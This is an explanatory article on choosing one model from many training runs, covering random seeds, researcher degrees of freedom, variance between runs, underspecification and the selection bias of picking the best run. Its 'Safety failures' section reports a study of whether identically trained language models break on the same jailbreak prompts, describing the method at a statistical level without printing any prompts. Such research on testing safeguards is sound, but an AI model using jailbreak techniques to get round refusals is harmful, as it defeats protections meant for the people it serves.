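# Choosing one model from many training runs: human judgement, random seeds and ensembles

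## What is chosen when one trained model is picked from many?

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer who has trained several models decides which one to use or publish. It is needed partly because training involves chance. A neural network starts from random numbers and usually goes through the data in random order, so training twice with the same program and data produces two different models. Their scores tend to be close but not identical, and the models can differ in ways the score does not measure. The developer's choice between them affects what the published score means.

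EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, first published the Pythia language models with one model of each size. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) later trained the five smallest sizes nine more times each for *PolyPythias*, using the same code, data and settings and changing only the random numbers. The largest of the five, with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), now exists in ten versions. Eight of the ten score close together on standard multiple-choice tests. The other two, whose training went through sudden spikes of error, score lower. Users still get the original version by default. It is one of the eight, but only by chance, since the other nine did not exist when it was published. If it had been one of the two weaker versions, researchers would have spent two years describing Pythia at that size as a weaker model than its design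 usually produces.

Each execution of the training procedure is a training run. The ten runs share a recipe, meaning everything the developer fixes beforehand: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the stopping rule, and the hyperparameters, which are settings the model does not learn from data, such as how far the weights move at each update. The runs differ in their random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator and so sets the initial weights and the order of the data. During each run, the training program saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. Pythia has 154 per run, so ten runs of one recipe produce 1,540 candidate models. To choose among them, a developer compares them on a validation set, which is data kept out of training for that purpose, and then scores the chosen model on a test set, which should have played no part in the choice.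 Instead of choosing one model, a developer can use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one answer, for instance by a vote.

Papers differ on whether the seed is part of the recipe. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) treats the seed as a hyperparameter to be tuned like any other. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw. The second definition is more helpful here because someone who trains the recipe again will usually get a new draw.

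### Seven decisions

Between the first run and the release, people make at least seven decisions, roughly in this order.

1. How many runs to make. Cost often settles this. When Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, retrained BERT, an early language model from Google, each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and they made 25. A study of robot-control models, *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), has one run for each experimental condition.

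2. What to vary. A developer can change the seed alone or the hyperparameters too. Even the seed comes apart: for one size of Pythia, van der Wal and colleagues released extra runs that changed only the data order or only the initial weights. Bethard objects to comparing two architectures by varying nothing but seeds, since this samples a small and biased slice of what each can produce.

3. Which runs to drop as failed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of a small language model, of which three ended with clearly worse predictions (perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, where lower is better, against 19.0 to 19.7 for the rest). The study was about how legible a model's internals are, and collapsed models come out as more legible, so keeping or dropping the three would have moved the result. The researchers fixed the exclusion rule before they computed any legibility figure,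 and they printed the excluded runs anyway.

4. Which checkpoint to take. The robot-control study always takes the last one and never consults success rates to choose. A developer who takes the checkpoint with the best validation score is making a second selection, inside each run.

5. Which tests to count, and with what weight. The chemistry paper *Adsorbate-Free Screening of Dissociative Water Adsorption on Nickel Nanoparticles* (2026) compares five seeds. Its authors adopted seed 10 as their reference model although it had the worst validation loss of the five, 0.171. Seed 42 had the best, 0.131, and slightly better precision and recall as well. On the other measures seed 10 was close to the average, and the authors grant that seed 42 would have been an equally suitable choice. A reader who cares about loss and a reader who wants a typical run would pick differently from the same five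 rows.

6. When to stop. The developer can fix the number of runs in advance or carry on until a score looks good enough. The second habit need not feel like a search at all. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of seeds in computer vision, points out that researchers change their models many times by trial and error, and may be hunting for a lucky seed without noticing.

7. Whether to keep one run or combine several. Bethard sorted 85 papers on language processing by what they used random seeds for. Twelve used them to select a single model and 13 to build an ensemble.

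### Researcher degrees of freedom

Most of these decisions have several answers that a careful reviewer would accept. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for such choices and measured how they affect a significance test. The term comes from statistics, where degrees of freedom are, loosely, the number of independent values needed to describe something. The Psychonomic Society's *Freedom of choice vs. undisclosed flexibility* gives the example of a researcher who might discard reaction times under 200 milliseconds, or under 250 or 300, or none.

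When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive in one study out of twenty. This holds only if the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 studies with no real effect, usually with two groups of 20 observations drawn from the same distribution, and allowed some common liberties in the analysis. When the researcher could report either of two correlated outcome measures or their average, the false-positive rate rose to 9.5%. Adding ten more observations per group when the first test failed gave 7.7%. The option to adjust for gender gave 11.7%, and the option to run three conditions and leave one out gave 12.6%. With all four liberties combined, the false-positive rate was 60.7%.

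They also took the same liberties in a study with real people. After adjusting for the age of each participant's father, they found that students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were significantly younger, by nearly a year and a half, than students who had heard another song. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, had readily admitted to dropping measures or participants to reach significance. By their account, everyone thought this was wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk" until the simulations showed how much damage it did.

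Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem arises mostly when researchers run a single analysis but choose its details after seeing the data, rather than when they try everything and report the best. Write *y* for the data, *φ* for the analyst's choices (exclusions, control variables and so on) and *T* for the resulting test. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes *T(y; φ)*. One who fishes computes many tests and reports *T(y; φ*<sub>best</sub>*(y))*. A third computes a single test, *T(y; φ(y))*, using choices that seemed sensible given the data. This researcher can truthfully say that there was only one analysis. But different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis, and a p-value depends on what would have happened with different data, so the bias arises without fishing or intent. Gelman and Loken regret the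 spread of the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" because it suggests deliberately trying out many analyses, and people who know they didn't do that conclude that they are safe.

A developer is in the same position when they see one run's curve dip and think of a rule for calling that run "failed". They apply only one rule, but they would have thought of another if the curve had looked different. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, in *The worst of both worlds*, compare errors in psychology and machine learning and find several that match. Psychologists steer towards statistical significance, often without meaning to, and machine-learning researchers towards beating the best published result. Both decide how to clean their data after seeing how the cleaning affects their results. Machine learning also has a counterpart to the 2011 simulation. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially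 Private Machine Learning* (2025) describes drawing ten runs at random from 500, presenting the best three as a "proposed method", and repeating this 1,000 times to count how often statistical tests show an improvement. Any such improvement is false, because there is no new method.

An important weakness of the analogy is that a machine-learning developer can test a model on examples that influenced neither its training nor its selection, whereas a psychologist's p-value typically comes from the same data that shaped the analysis. If only the validation set guided the seven decisions, the test score is a fair measure of the chosen model, however opportunistic those decisions were. The closest equivalent in psychology is a replication with new participants, which requires running the experiment again. Machine-learning datasets are also often large, which leaves less noise to exploit. *Which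 Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that the gain from reporting the best of several seeds had almost disappeared by 5,000 examples.

This protection weakens if a developer looks at the test score, changes something and looks again, because the test set then becomes a second validation set. The held-out sample also normally comes from the same source as the training data. Hullman and colleagues list the assumption that future data will resemble the training data among the most commonly cited weaknesses of applied machine learning.

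### Intentional, conventional and arbitrary choices

The psychologists' term covers any choice with more than one defensible answer, however much the person choosing knew about the consequences. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) uses that knowledge to classify the choices made in designing a model. Developers make an intentional choice because they know its effect and want it, as when they add a penalty during training that reduces bias against a group. They make a conventional choice out of habit, convenience or lack of an alternative, without knowing its effect. An example is copying popular hyperparameters without checking that they suit the task. The standard example of an arbitrary choice is the random seed. Its relation to the finished model is indeterminate, and developers can learn its effect only by training the model and examining the result.

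Ganesh and colleagues say that few real choices belong wholly to one kind. The seed, for instance, is the standard example of an arbitrary choice, but in practice it is mostly set by convention. Choi and colleagues read the documentation of 200 fine-tuned language models (existing models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose), drawn at random from the more popular ones on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 110 that list a fixed seed, 92 list 42, usually because the training library fills it in. The developers of those 92 probably never compared seeds, so they avoid the bias of picking the best run but don't know whether 42 gave them a good run or a poor one.

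A developer can make an intentional choice before training, based on earlier research, but nothing known beforehand can guide an arbitrary one. The only way to make an arbitrary choice well is to train several models and compare them. Ganesh and colleagues warn that this is expensive and that the comparison can overfit, favouring a model that does well on the validation data but on little else.

### The recipe and the model

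Sellam and colleagues made their 25 copies of BERT because researchers kept testing one published checkpoint and drawing conclusions about the training procedure behind it. Let *L(s)* be the true performance of the model trained from seed *s*. A claim about the model concerns *L(s)* for the one seed that was kept, while a claim about the procedure concerns the whole spread of *L* over seeds, usually its average, *θ* = E[*L(S)*]. The two can differ even for a famous model. The original BERT did better than all 25 copies at recognising duplicate questions and worse than they did on a reading-comprehension test. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this, but anyone who had only the original would have attributed both results to BERT's design.

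Picking the best seed gives a misleading picture of the training recipe. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* describes a competition team that fine-tuned a model once at each of four training-set sizes, always with seed 42. The error fell from .049 to .035 as the training set grew to 2,600 items. When the team retrained at every size with three new seeds, the average error was nearly the same at each size, between .0397 and .0407. The original run with 2,600 items had the lowest error of all sixteen, but new runs with 2,600 items did slightly worse on average than new runs with 2,000. The original model did score .035, but the results did not support the claim that more data helps at these sizes.

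Picking a single model can be entirely legitimate. Bethard counts choosing a seed by validation score among the safe uses of seeds, and considers it risky to leave the seed untuned, because that understates what an architecture can reach. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026), for instance, trained seven seeds and used the one with the best validation accuracy (in one domain 86.0%, against an average of 85.6%) for everything that followed. This is fine as long as readers take the later results as results for that model. A hospital that plans to run one particular model needs to know how that model performs, and the results of the other runs don't matter to it. As Choi and colleagues stress, a hospital that plans to retrain the same set-up on its own patients' records is in a different position. Its model will come from a new random run and, strictly speaking, a new recipe, because the data have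 changed, so the chosen model's score is a poor guide to how the new one will perform.

Developers do not always specify which kind of claim they are making. In two of the model descriptions that Choi and colleagues read, the developers say the released model was the best of three seeds but report only that run. The release notes for *ConvMemory v2* (2026), a tool for searching past conversations, are clearer. The headline score of 0.6560 is an estimate from five seeds whose checkpoints were not saved. The downloadable model comes from a separately exported run with seed 7, and the developers tell users to expect a similar but not identical result.

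In differentially private training, picking the best seed is wrong even for a single model. This kind of training adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person in the data. The privacy guarantee assumes that the noise is random, so *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* says the developer must draw the seed at random and may not go back for a better one.

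## How much do training runs of the same recipe differ?

Training runs of the same recipe usually produce models with nearly the same average score. The models differ much more in which questions they answer correctly and in how well they handle inputs unlike the training data. Some recipes are also unstable, so that most runs score about the same but an occasional one finishes several points lower. To measure these differences, a developer first has to account for two kinds of noise that would change a score even if every run produced an equally good model.

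### Three sources of spread

Suppose a developer trains a language model twice with the same recipe, and the two models score 71% and 73% on a test. The second may really be better, meaning that its true performance *L(s)* is higher. But chance also enters when a language model answers. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word and the program draws one, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The test is also finite. A different set of questions of the same kind might have put the first model ahead. A score therefore has three parts:

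*score = L(s) + I + A*

Here *I* is luck with the test items and *A* is luck in sampling the answers. Asking the same model the same questions again changes only *A*. Retraining changes all three. It changes *I* because each new model gets a somewhat different set of questions wrong.

*A* is the easiest to measure. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. During its development, the team ran the same tests three times on each of 14 models. They averaged the resulting standard deviations (roughly, how far a score typically lies from its average) over the 14 models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints these averages.

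| Benchmark | What it tests | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval | chat answers, graded by another model | 1.24 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 0.56 |
| LiveCodeBench (average of ten passes) | programming | 0.29 |
| MMLU | knowledge across many subjects | 0.22 |
| PopQA | factual recall | 0.16 |

The difference between two single-run scores is noisier than either score by a factor of √2. On GPQA, that noise is about 2.1 points, so a two-point lead could easily come from random variation between runs alone, while on MMLU it could not. This is partly because of the size of the test. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) points out that the GPQA Diamond version has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point.

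Developers can reduce this noise by repeating the test and averaging the scores, since the average of *k* passes varies √*k* times less than a single pass. The Olmo team moved LiveCodeBench from the noisy group to the stable one this way. Developers can't always make the sampling less random. Ettinger and colleagues found that their reasoning models' output degenerated quickly when they reduced the randomness, so they kept the randomness moderate and averaged several passes on the small benchmarks.

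Scores on very small tests remain somewhat noisy even after heavy averaging. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores on a 30-question mathematics competition, each averaged over 32 answers per question. Rescoring the same checkpoints still gave a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points. By the square-root rule, with one answer per question the standard deviation would be roughly 4 to 7 points. The scores of three separate training runs of the paper's method had a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

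Studies that retrain a model and test each copy once cannot separate these sources. *On-Policy Self-Training* reports a spread across three training seeds of 1.0 point on GPQA and 0.1 on MMLU when the models reasoned before answering. The Olmo figures show much the same pattern for models that were not retrained, so answer noise may account for a good part of it.

Sometimes the training run is clearly the largest source of variation in scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. They tested each model on the same 1,000 questions and always took the most probable next word, which removes the randomness of sampling. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They put the usual error bar for a test of that size at ±3.4 points. Nearly all of the gap comes from logic,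 one of three subjects in the average, where the weakest model scored 35.6 and the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. The weakest model also left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran this check after writing down five conclusions about data and training methods that rested on differences smaller than 7.7 points, and then dropped all five. They calculate that, with a spread this large, reliably detecting a 3.2-point improvement would take about 40 runs of each recipe. However, their estimate of the spread is imprecise because it comes from only three runs. They estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

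### Lucky seeds in image classification

A standard image classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, so its score varies only with the training run and the choice of test images. In 2021 David Picard trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 10,000 different seeds, taking half a minute per run. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* reports that accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Researchers in the field would have considered a gain of 1.8 points worth publishing. Longer training raised the average but did not narrow the spread. On the much larger ImageNet, 50 seeds for each of three networks gave standard deviations of about 0.1 points and gaps of roughly half a point between the best and worst runs. Those runs all started from already trained networks, so they probably understate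 how much results would vary with full retraining.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, using 60,000 runs of a similar network on the same pictures at each of several training lengths. He split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. They did after short training, but hardly at all after full training. The best quarter of fully trained runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

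The explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. Each image has its own error rate over many runs, *ε*<sub>i</sub>. One test image, for instance, was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. When this holds across the whole test set of *n* images, a run's score behaves like the average of *n* biased coin flips, and its variance is

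*(1/n²) Σ ε*<sub>i</sub>*(1 − ε*<sub>i</sub>*)*.

For the fully trained networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Only the small excess in variance reflects real differences in quality. From it, Jordan estimates that accuracy on fresh images varies between runs by about 0.033 points. Almost all of the observed spread came from chance in how each run did on the particular 10,000 test images. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeats the analysis with a much faster training method and 10,000 runs per setting. The variance on fresh data was again at least five times smaller than on the test set.

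For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a formula that estimates the variance of the test score between runs without retraining. The variance is approximately the error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test items. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 test items, the standard deviation between equally good models is 0.7 points. The formula assumes that runs are calibrated as a group, so among the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% should be cats. It also assumes that runs hardly differ in true quality. Across 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10, the formula's predictions closely matched the observed variance.

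It is hard to say how much of the 1.8-point range from 2021 was real. The later result suggests that much of it was luck with the test images, but short training can leave real differences between runs. In Jordan's shortest training runs, which made four passes through the data, the standard deviation across runs was 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 on fresh data.

Jordan also found two exceptions among fully trained models. The first is that some fine-tuning is unstable. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation between runs of the smaller model was 0.80 points on the test set and an estimated 0.21 on fresh data. For the larger model it was 2.24 and an estimated 2.08, so a run that scored badly on the test set had usually produced a worse model. The second exception arises when the test images differ in kind from the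 training images. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs varied by an estimated 0.034 points on new photographs of the same sort and by 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. Jordan could not explain why they varied more on the sketches.

### Language models trained from scratch

The PolyPythias runs are the main public evidence on repeated pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Van der Wal and colleagues found that only two of the 50 runs, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters, scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were the 410-million-parameter runs with error spikes. Statistics of their weights began to depart from the normal pattern long before their scores fell. A developer could in principle use this to stop a bad run early, but the forecast of a run's final score became reliable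 only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual multiple-choice answers of runs that differed only in seed, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training, when the models had barely begun to give non-random answers, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Two models with nearly equal scores were therefore often right about different questions.

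Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked below the level of answers, at the probabilities that the same models assign to the next word. Write *p* and *q* for the probabilities from two seeds. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]*,

summed over all possible next words *w*. It is zero when the two models predict identically. Averaged over 4,662 positions in held-out text and over pairs of seeds, it changes in four phases. At first all models are close to uniform guessing and the distance barely moves. Between about steps 16 and 256 they learn how common each word is and become much more alike. From there to about step 2,000 they begin to use context, each in its own way, and move apart sharply. After that they slowly converge again. Every model's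 predictions improve throughout, so for a while the runs grow less similar to each other while each gets closer to the real text.

Model size matters most in the last phase, when larger models reconverge faster and the smallest end training about as far apart as they began. The five seeds compared here include one of the two unstable 410-million-parameter runs, which if anything should make the largest size look less consistent than it usually is. The standardised scores of van der Wal and colleagues do not show whether test scores follow the same trend, because they rescaled the scores separately within each size.

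How much runs converge also depends on the kind of word. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs come to agree on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the" or "of", but agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they differ more after training than before it. A benchmark made mostly of common language would miss these differences.

### Underspecification and stress tests

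D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that equally good models often differ systematically. If the models only disagreed at random on borderline cases, a developer could pick any of them and lose little. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This matters in practice when those models behave differently on other data.

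They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate *β − 1/D*, where *β* measures how readily the disease spreads and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Case counts from those weeks determine this rate but not *β* and *D* separately. Many pairs of values therefore fit the data equally well, and the pair the fitting program returns depends on where it starts. Two such fits predicted peak infection numbers that differed by orders of magnitude.

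A neural network has millions of such undetermined quantities. Nobody can list the equally good solutions by hand, so D'Amour and colleagues sample them by retraining. Their protocol has four steps, shown here with their ImageNet experiment.

1. Train the recipe several times, changing only something that should not matter. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds.

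2. Confirm that the models score alike on ordinary held-out data. The 50 copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points.

3. Give all of them a stress test, meaning an evaluation aimed at some property that the intended use requires. A stress test can use data changed in a known way, compare groups within the data, or alter single inputs and watch whether the output changes when it should not. Here it was the same images, heavily pixelated. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the original figure.

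4. Check whether the variation is large, whether the ordinary score predicts it, and whether it reflects consistent differences between models. Scores on ordinary images had no detectable correlation with scores on the pixelated ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped.

The drop from 75.9% to 19.7% is a separate problem from the spread between copies. Pixelation hurts every copy, so a developer would discover the drop by testing any one of them, but would have to test several to learn that some handle pixelation much better than others. The spread also depends on the type of stress. When the researchers changed the images' brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

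The last check was a permutation test, which estimates how often errors scattered at random among the models would produce as much variation as the models showed. On ordinary ImageNet images this would happen about one time in five, which agrees with the independent errors that Jordan later measured. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, it would happen about one time in 500. The standard deviation on ObjectNet was only 0.2 points, but pairs of models disagreed on half the images, compared with 16% of the ordinary ImageNet images.

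More training data did not remove the differences between runs. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 fine-tuned copies of a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The standard deviation fell to 0.8 points on pixelated images but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only how fine-tuning began. The models' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. More noise was expected because the new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard one, but the extra variation was still unlikely to be chance after allowing for the difference in size (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable for the four familiar cameras but clearly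 differed in reliability for the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard test results to distinguish between these two models.

### Safety failures

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and people try to get round the refusals with jailbreaks, which reword or disguise the request. Safety testers usually try many jailbreaks on one checkpoint. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether another run of the same recipe would fail on the same jailbreaks.

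Chang and colleagues started from one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 data recipes (different selections and mixtures of text), with three seeds per recipe. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. Each model answered the same 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, and an automated judge marked whether each answer was a refusal. A model's profile records the share of answers to each prompt in which it did not refuse, and the correlation between two profiles shows whether the models fail on the same prompts. With only 20 answers per prompt, random variation would keep even identical models from correlating perfectly. To remove this answer noise *A*, they divided each correlation by a factor based on how closely a model's profile from one half of its answers matches its profile from the other half.

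The failure patterns of two models from the same pretraining run, with different safety-training seeds, correlated at 0.984 on average. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs of the same data recipe, and 0.779 for models from different data recipes. The drop from changing the pretraining seed was therefore about five times the further drop from also changing the data recipe. The three correlations were in the same order for all 25 data recipes.

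Much of the 0.811 correlation comes from prompts that nearly every model refuses or nearly every model answers. For a subset of prompts that combined 91 standard disguises with 300 requests, Chang and colleagues subtracted the general strength of each disguise and the general difficulty of each request. The gap in correlation between pairs of models that shared a pretraining run and pairs that didn't then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The disguise that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that differed only in safety-training seed, and in 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed.

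The data mattered more for overall failure rate, accounting for 49% of the differences between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. Even so, ranking two data recipes by a single model from each gave the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

The study's main weakness is its automated judge, which often missed refusals. The judge put the average failure rate at 53%, which the researchers' audit lowered to 28%. Such errors could make models from the same pretraining run look more alike than they are, because those models write similar answers and the judge may misclassify them in the same way. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The correlation was higher for pairs of models that shared a pretraining run than for pairs that did not, by 0.156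 with the hand labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels. The 95% interval for the hand-labelled gap is 0.036 to 0.294, so the direction of the effect seems reliable but its size is less certain. The gap also persisted when they replaced the safety data with other public datasets.

### Why the same seed gives a different model

Chang and colleagues repeated one of their pretraining runs twice with the same seed, and very little of the original pattern of failures was preserved. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They also used the original code and data, and checked that the starting weights matched bit for bit. After safety training, the failure patterns of models from different runs of this seed had a correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run and 0.814 between models from different seeds.

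The cause is rounding error. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one execution to the next. Because the computer rounds at each step, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Each update to the weights builds on the one before, and training amplifies the difference. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce the usual disagreement between runs, although the effect depended on how long training lasted.

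Hardware differences explain little of the result, since the two repeats ran on the same kind of hardware and still correlated at only 0.851. Chang and colleagues also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with an earlier run, and detected no extra similarity in either case. Strictly, *L(s)* therefore depends on the whole run, not just on *s*. Publishing the weights lets others recreate the model, but publishing the seed does so only if the training software also forces every calculation into a fixed order.

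### What nobody has measured at frontier scale

This evidence comes from small models because large ones are too expensive to train repeatedly. The largest example that Chang and colleagues cite is a set of ten models with seven billion parameters each, which differed only in their starting weights. Each took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days pretraining their 32-billion-parameter model, mostly on 1,024 processors. They ran each of the shorter stages after pretraining several times, with different learning rates and other settings. A developer who works this way sees some of the variation from later training but none from pretraining. In the 150-model study, changing the seed for pretraining affected which prompts a model failed on more than changing it for any other stage.

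The small-model results do not show clearly whether runs differ less as models get larger. Fehlauer and colleagues found larger models more alike in their predictions, but their largest had 410 million parameters. The gap that Chang and colleagues measured between sharing and not sharing a pretraining run showed no clear trend: it was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The only unstable PolyPythias runs were at the largest size, and the 7.7-point swing between Greek fine-tuning runs happened in a model of 36 billion parameters. Frontier models may agree closely on common questions and still differ in their rare failures. With one pretraining run, a developer cannot tell whether a weakness found in testing comes from the recipe or would disappear, perhaps replaced by another, if they trained the model again.

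## What happens to a score when the best run is picked?

If a developer trains several models and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will usually be higher than the model's true performance. Part of the winner's lead over the other runs is real, because better models tend to score higher. The rest is luck, which will not recur on new data.

### Real gain and selection bias

Suppose the developer trains *K* models from one recipe and scores each of them once. The score of run *k* is

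*x*<sub>k</sub> *= L*<sub>k</sub> *+ e*<sub>k</sub>

Here *L*<sub>k</sub> is the run's true performance and *e*<sub>k</sub> is the error, which comes from chance in the choice of test items and in the sampling of answers. True performance varies around the recipe's average *θ* with a standard deviation of *τ*. The error averages zero, has a standard deviation of *σ*, and does not depend on true performance. Both are normally distributed. The calculation has four steps.

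1. The scores vary more than the models do. When two independent quantities add up, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up too. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of *√(τ² + σ²)*.

2. The highest of *K* scores lies on average *c* standard deviations above the mean, where *c* is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The winner's score therefore exceeds the recipe's average by *c√(τ² + σ²)*.

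3. True performance supplies a fraction *τ²/(τ² + σ²)* of the variance in scores, and with normal distributions the same fraction of any run's lead is real on average. The developer picked the winner by its score alone, so this applies to the winner as well. Multiplying the lead by the fraction gives a real gain of *cτ²/√(τ² + σ²)*.

4. The rest of the lead, *cσ²/√(τ² + σ²)*, is the selection bias of the best run: the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true performance.

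If ten runs have *τ* = 0.5 points and *σ* = 1 point, their scores have a standard deviation of 1.12 points, and the best run is expected to score 1.72 points above the average. Only a fifth of the variance comes from true performance, so 0.34 points of that lead are real and 1.38 are bias. If a more precise test cuts *σ* to 0.1, the expected lead shrinks to 0.78 points, but 0.75 of them are real. The developer then reports a smaller improvement even though the chosen model is better.

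The last two rows of the table apply the formula to Jordan's measurements of how much runs vary on the test set and on fresh data.

| Ten runs of | *τ* | *σ* | Winner's lead | Real gain | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the example | 0.5 | 1 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 1.38 |
| the example with a precise test | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| fully trained CIFAR-10 networks | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
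| the larger BERT, fine-tuned | 2.08 | 0.83 | 3.45 | 2.97 | 0.47 |

Picking the best of ten runs barely raises the score for the image networks but raises it a lot for BERT. The BERT figures may be too high because they assume that scores are normally distributed. If a few failed runs caused much of the spread, the gain would be smaller than estimated, since failures stretch only the lower end of the distribution.

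Training more runs does not change the fraction of the lead that is real, because *K* enters only through *c*. In the first example, going from ten runs to a hundred raises the real gain from 0.34 to 0.56 points, but it also raises the bias in the score from 1.38 to 2.24. A larger test set raises the fraction, because the error *σ* is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items. A test four times as long halves *σ*.

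Noise also makes the developer's choice worse. With a perfect test, picking the best of ten runs in the example would raise true performance by *cτ*, or 0.77 points. With the noisy test, the gain is less than half that. Cawley and Talbot (2010) named both problems in their title, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. Overfitting here means choosing between models based on accidental features of the validation data. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Cawley and Talbot showed that the bias from choosing among *C* configurations on *n* examples scales as *√(log C / n)*. For equally good models, the four steps lead to the same rule, because *σ* falls as *1/√n* and *c* grows roughly as *√(2 log K)*. This approximation for *c* is poor when there are few runs, giving 2.15 instead of 1.54 for ten.

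### Shared errors and fresh data

Developers usually score all their runs on the same test set. If its questions happen to be easy, every score rises by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same, so picking the best run does not select for this error. The shared error remains in the published score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Only the part of the error that differs between runs belongs in *σ*. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the unshared part is *√(1 − ρ)* times that of the whole error. Among equally good models, a correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the selection bias.

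The correlation between models must be measured on the score used to rank them. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined five fine-tuned versions of one small language model on two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 mathematics problems). With all questions pooled, the models' results typically correlated at about 0.90. The correlation was only 0.46 on the plain average of the two benchmark scores, the kind of score leaderboards rank by. MMLU dominates the pooled figure because it has more questions, but GSM8K supplied 91% of the variance of the average because having fewer questions makes its score noisier.

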